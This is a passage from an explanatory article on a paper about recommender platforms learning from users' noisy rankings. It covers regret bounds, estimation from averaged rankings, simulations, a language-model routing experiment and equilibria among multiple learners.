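| Temperature | Win share | Typical error of the estimate |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 99.97% | Usually no losses at all, so the estimate is 1 |
| 0.5 | 69.0% | 0.03 |
| 5 | 52.0% | 0.3 |
| 50 | 50.2% | 3, before the cutoff |

At a temperature of 0.05, an option with an advantage of 0.4 has about a 72% chance of winning all 1,000 comparisons. If it does, the platform can't distinguish its advantage from one of 0.9. At a temperature of 50, the user orders the options almost at random, so a difference of one percentage point in the win share changes the estimate by 2, the whole distance from −1 to 1.

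The error bound that Liu and colleagues prove contains the factor

$$\tau\big(e^{1/\tau}+1\big)^2.$$

This is about 13 at its lowest, near a temperature of 1.4, and about 35 at 0.5. At 0.1 it is about 49 million.

### Undoing the average

A long-lived user's rankings give the platform estimates of empirical means, which mix old visits with recent ones. Suppose an option's mean is 0.50 after 100 showings and 0.56 after 150. Its total value was 50 at first and 84 later, so the last 50 showings added 34, or 0.68 each. For a mean that goes from $m_1$ after $n_1$ showings to $m_2$ after $n_2$, the average value in between is

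$$\frac{n_2 m_2 - n_1 m_1}{n_2 - n_1}.$$

The platform knows the show counts exactly but only estimates the means. If its estimate of the later mean is 0.02 too high, the estimated total is 3 too high. This produces an error of 0.06 per showing when spread over 50 showings, but an error of 3 when estimating the value of the 150th showing alone. Liu and colleagues therefore divide the run into long blocks of rounds, estimate one value per block for each option, and average the blocks.

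Long blocks cause a different error when values change. Suppose a restaurant like C is worth 0.2 in the first half of a period, when the platform shows it 250 times, and 0.9 in the second half, when it is shown 50 times. With one block for each half, the estimates are 0.2 and 0.9, and their average is the true time average of 0.55. With a single block for the whole period, the estimate is the empirical mean, about 0.32.

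The error also depends on how evenly the platform shows the option over time. With the two blocks, the average is $3m_2 - 2m_1$, so an error of 0.02 in the final mean becomes 0.06. If the platform had shown the restaurant equally often in both halves, the average would equal $m_2$, and the error would stay at 0.02. The method is therefore less precise for options the platform has started to show less often.

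Liu and colleagues set the reference option's value to 0 in every round, which can change how a long-lived user ranks two restaurants, because the user's averages for them can cover different days. They justify this choice on the grounds that regret depends only on differences between options' values. The choice is harmless for one-time visitors and for users who know every option's value.

Suppose A and the reference are both worth 0.2 in the first 100 rounds and 0.6 in the next 100. The user visits A 90 times in the first half and 10 times in the second, and visits the reference 10 times in the first half and 90 times in the second. A's average ends at 0.24 and the reference's at 0.56. The formula gives A an advantage of −3.2 in the second half, although the two were equal throughout. To avoid this, the platform needs a reference whose value stays constant.

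### Choosing the next page

Durmann and Kleber call an algorithm no-regret if its expected regret is sublinear. Many such algorithms require full information, meaning a value for every option. The estimates supply these values, even for options that weren't on the latest page, so Liu and colleagues can use a standard algorithm as a component.

For long-lived users, their simulations use an algorithm called follow-the-regularised-leader. It favours options with high totals but subtracts a penalty for concentrating on a few of them. With two options and a quadratic penalty, the probability of choosing A for a slot is

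$$\frac12 + \frac{\lambda}{2}\,(\text{total of A} - \text{total of B}),$$

cut off at 0 and 1. The learning rate λ sets how quickly the algorithm reacts. If λ is 0.001 and A's total is ahead by 400, the probability is 0.7.

The platform estimates averages from the rankings, then multiplies each by the number of rounds to get a total, which also multiplies the errors. After a million rounds, an error of 0.01 in the difference between two averages becomes an error of 10,000 in the difference between their totals. With λ at 0.001, that is enough to switch the algorithm from always showing A to never showing it. With λ at 0.00001, the same error changes the probability of showing A by only 0.05. Liu and colleagues therefore require an algorithm that reacts slowly, which also delays its response to real differences.

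Finally, the platform fills a share γ of the slots by uniform random choice, much as Exp3 does. With 10 options and γ = 0.1, each option has at least a 1% chance of filling any given slot. This may yield few comparisons, because an option and the reference must appear on the same page. If both have only the minimum chance, a three-slot page includes both about once in 1,700 rounds. If the platform gave half its slots to the reference, they would appear together about once in 45 rounds.

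### What the algorithms guarantee

The guarantees depend on the utility variation P, which is the sum of the changes in the options' values from each round to the next. The table shows how fast regret can grow, leaving out constants and logarithmic factors. For long-lived users, we chose the learning rate that gives the best bound. The last column assumes a million rounds and P = 1.

| User | What the user ranks | Variation must grow more slowly than | Regret bound | Average loss per round |
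|---|---|---|---|---|
| One-time visitors | All options | T | $P^{1/3}T^{2/3}$ | 0.01 |
| One-time visitors | Only those shown | T | $P^{1/5}T^{4/5}$ | 0.06 |
| Long-lived | All options | No limit | $T^{5/6}$ | 0.10 |
| Long-lived | Only those shown | $T^{1/3}$ | $P^{1/8}T^{23/24}$ | 0.56 |

When a long-lived user ranks all options by their past averages, recovering the option values requires no limit on how much they vary over time, because a long average changes slowly even when the values behind it jump. If values lie between −1 and 1, one more round can move an average over t rounds by at most 2/t.

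For a long-lived user who ranks only the options shown, regret is barely sublinear. The average loss per round shrinks like $T^{-1/24}$ at best, so reducing it to 0.1 would take $10^{24}$ rounds, even ignoring constant factors.

The limit of $T^{1/3}$ comes from the length of the blocks. Leaving out constants and logarithms, the proof uses blocks of $T^{5/6}/\sqrt{P}$ rounds and estimates each mean from a window of $T^{2/3}$ rounds. With a million rounds and a variation $P$ of 1, the blocks have 100,000 rounds and the window has 10,000. As variation increases, the blocks must be shorter so that each covers less change. At a variation of $T^{1/3}$, or 100 here, a block is no longer than the window needed to estimate its endpoints.

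These results are consistent with the earlier impossibility result for long-lived users, which requires a temperature close to zero. In that example, option b either improves to 1 in the last phase or stays at 0.2, and a user without noise keeps ranking it ahead of a in both cases. Suppose the platform shows a throughout phase 1 and b from then on, and the temperature is 0.5. At the end of phase 2, a's average is 0.1 and b's is 0.2, and b comes first 55% of the time. After another T rounds, if b improved, its average is 0.6 and it comes first 73% of the time. If b stayed at 0.2, it still comes first 55% of the time, so the platform can distinguish the two cases by how often b comes first.

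Liu and colleagues leave open whether the limit on variation is necessary at a constant temperature when long-lived users rank only the options shown. An algorithm that works without the limit, or a proof that none exists, would settle the question.

For one-time visitors, some limit on variation in the values is necessary at higher temperatures too. Suppose the temperature is 1, b is always worth 0, and a is worth 1 on 34.6% of days and −0.5 on the rest. Option a ranks first half the time, although its average value is 0.02 higher than b's. If we reverse the signs of a's values, it still ranks first half the time, but its average value is now 0.02 lower than b's. No algorithm can distinguish these two cases from the rankings. Values that jump like this have a variation proportional to T.

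### Simulations with ten options

Liu and colleagues simulated 10 options over 10 million rounds, with pages of 3, 5 or 10 slots and a temperature of 0.5, 1 or 2. They ran each configuration with 10 random seeds. For each configuration, they tuned the estimation window, the exploration rate and, for long-lived users, the block length, and reported the combination with the lowest final average regret. The results therefore show what the algorithm can do with well-chosen parameters, which a platform would have to choose before knowing the outcome.

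For long-lived users who ranked only the options shown, Liu and colleagues report sublinear regret when total variation was $T^{0.3}$, $T^{0.5}$ or $T^{0.7}$. The last two values exceed the limit in the theorem, and the researchers suggest that the algorithm is more robust than the theory indicates.

The evidence for this is limited, partly because the blocks were long. The researchers tried lengths of 3, 5 and 10 million rounds. The algorithm sets every estimate to 0 until the first block ends, so it shows random pages for at least the first 30% of the run. With blocks of 10 million rounds, it never uses an estimate to choose a page.

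The simulated changes in value also make the results hard to interpret. The values moved in a random direction at each step, so many of the changes cancelled out. With $T^{0.3}$, the total variation was about 126, but a rough calculation suggests that each option's value moved by only 0.01 to 0.02 over the whole run. The case that meets the theorem's condition was therefore close to a test with fixed values.

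With $T^{0.7}$, a typical value could drift across its entire range in less than a million rounds. Over ten million rounds, an option's good and bad periods would partly average out, so no fixed option would stay far ahead. Average regret would therefore tend to fall even on random pages, and a comparison with random pages would show how much of the decline came from learning.

The simulations also couldn't use the settings from the proof. With 10 options and ten million rounds, the theorem for long-lived users requires a window of about 22 billion rounds at 95% confidence. The simulations used windows of 50,000 to 150,000 rounds.

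### Choosing between four language models

Liu and colleagues also applied the algorithm to language-model routing, in which a service decides which model should answer a user's prompt. The options were Qwen3-32B, Phi-4, GPT-4o and Llama-3.1-70B. The prompts came from HH-RLHF, a public dataset for training helpful and harmless assistants. The researchers took the values from a reward model, trained to predict how much people will like a response, and simulated rankings from them.

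Each page contained two, three or four responses, and the temperatures were again 0.5, 1 and 2. Average regret fell over time. Liu and colleagues plot it in their conference slides on a scale from about 0.10 to 0.40.

The simulated user ranked models by their average scores so far. A real user comparing several answers to the same prompt would probably rank those answers instead, which is closer to how a one-time visitor behaves. All the prompts came at random from one dataset, so the test didn't include the shift from creative writing to coding that Liu and colleagues give as a reason for learning online.

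Regret was measured against the best single model for all prompts. Suppose half the prompts ask for stories and half for code. One model scores 0.9 on stories and 0.5 on code, and the other does the reverse. Either model alone averages 0.7, so a router that averages 0.7 has no regret, although one that chose a model for each prompt could average 0.9.

### Routing each prompt separately

Most recent work on routing uses the prompt to choose a model. A live router normally receives bandit feedback because running every prompt through all K models would multiply the cost by K, as *ParetoBandit* (2026) points out. *OrcaRouter* (2026) starts with full-information data collected offline and can then keep learning from bandit feedback. *LLM Routing with Dueling Feedback* (2025) is closer to the ranking problem because its router learns from which of two responses a user prefers. It uses the Bradley–Terry–Luce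 model, which is the Plackett–Luce model for two options, to look for the best LLM for each prompt.

Even scoring only the chosen model's responses can be expensive. Wei, Pal and colleagues (2026), in *Online Learning with LLM Experts from Limited Feedback*, study a router that can afford only m scores over T prompts. It can go back to earlier prompts and request scores for the most informative ones. If d is the number of features that describe a prompt, regret is at most of order

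$$\frac{dT}{\sqrt m} \quad\text{or}\quad dT\sqrt{\frac{K}{m}},$$

apart from logarithmic factors. The first bound applies when each request reveals the scores of all K models, and the second when it reveals only the score of the model that answered. With four models, the router therefore needs four times as many requests for the same guarantee.

*Learning to Route LLMs from Bandit Feedback* (Wei, Yang and colleagues, 2025) compares a router called BaRP with two routers that need scores from every model during training. BaRP trains on only the chosen model's score and cost. It learns to favour models that balance the two well, and the operator can change the balance later without retraining.

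| Method | Score on five familiar tasks | Score on all eight tasks | Cost per 1,000 prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| BaRP | 73.6% | 70.8% | $0.47 |
| GraphRouter | 65.4% | 60.6% | $0.94 |
| RouterDC | 63.7% | 56.5% | $0.79 |
| Largest model only | 70.9% | 68.5% | $3.29 |

BaRP scored about 10 percentage points higher than GraphRouter across all eight tasks, at half the cost. Its lead over the largest model on the familiar tasks came entirely from Natural Questions, a set of factual questions, where BaRP scored 43% and the largest model scored 29%. On the other four familiar tasks, both averaged about 81%. BaRP therefore reduced cost more consistently than it improved quality.

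The comparison doesn't show that getting less feedback is better, because the routers also differ in design. BaRP also had an advantage in training over a live router, which usually gets one chance with each prompt. The training setup hid the scores of the models BaRP didn't choose, but BaRP went through the same prompts 100 times and could try a different model each time.

### When several learners interact

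So far, an option's value hasn't depended on what other users choose, but on a ride-sharing or dating platform it often does. Suppose two drivers choose between a north road and a south road every day, and each gets 1 for having a road to themselves and 0 for sharing it. If they take different roads and swap every day, each gets 1 per day. If one driver always took the north road while the other kept alternating, that driver would get only 0.5 per day on average.

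This pattern is a coarse correlated equilibrium, meaning no player could do better on average by switching to one fixed choice while the others carried on. If the drivers instead both took the north road one day and the south road the next, each would get 0. Either could average 0.5 by always taking the north road, so that pattern isn't an equilibrium.

A player's average regret is how much more it would have gained per round, on average, by always making the best fixed choice. If every player's average regret is at most 0.02, the combined record of their choices is an approximate coarse correlated equilibrium, in which no player could gain more than 0.02 by switching to a fixed choice. Liu and colleagues apply this result to a platform that runs one learner for each user and receives only the users' rankings.

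The values now change because the other players change their behaviour. If every learner adjusts slowly enough, utility variation stays within the required limit, so the platform needn't assume this separately. Convergence can still be extremely slow. For long-lived users who rank only the options they tried, the guaranteed upper bound on the possible gain shrinks like $T^{-1/27}$, ignoring constants and logarithms, even with the best learning rate. In simulations of random two-player games, the possible gain decreased over time in every setting.

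The result concerns the record over all rounds. Durmann and Kleber note that general no-regret guarantees don't ensure that the players' current behaviour settles down. The latest round may therefore be far from an equilibrium, so the platform has to draw its final recommendations from the average of the joint strategies over the whole run.

At a temperature near zero, it may still be possible to reach an equilibrium, even though sublinear regret is impossible. If users rank all options by their average value so far, the top option is the best response to the other players' average behavior. A platform that always chooses this option is running fictitious play, a method from 1951. Fictitious play converges to an equilibrium in some games, but it can have linear regret when values change arbitrarily.
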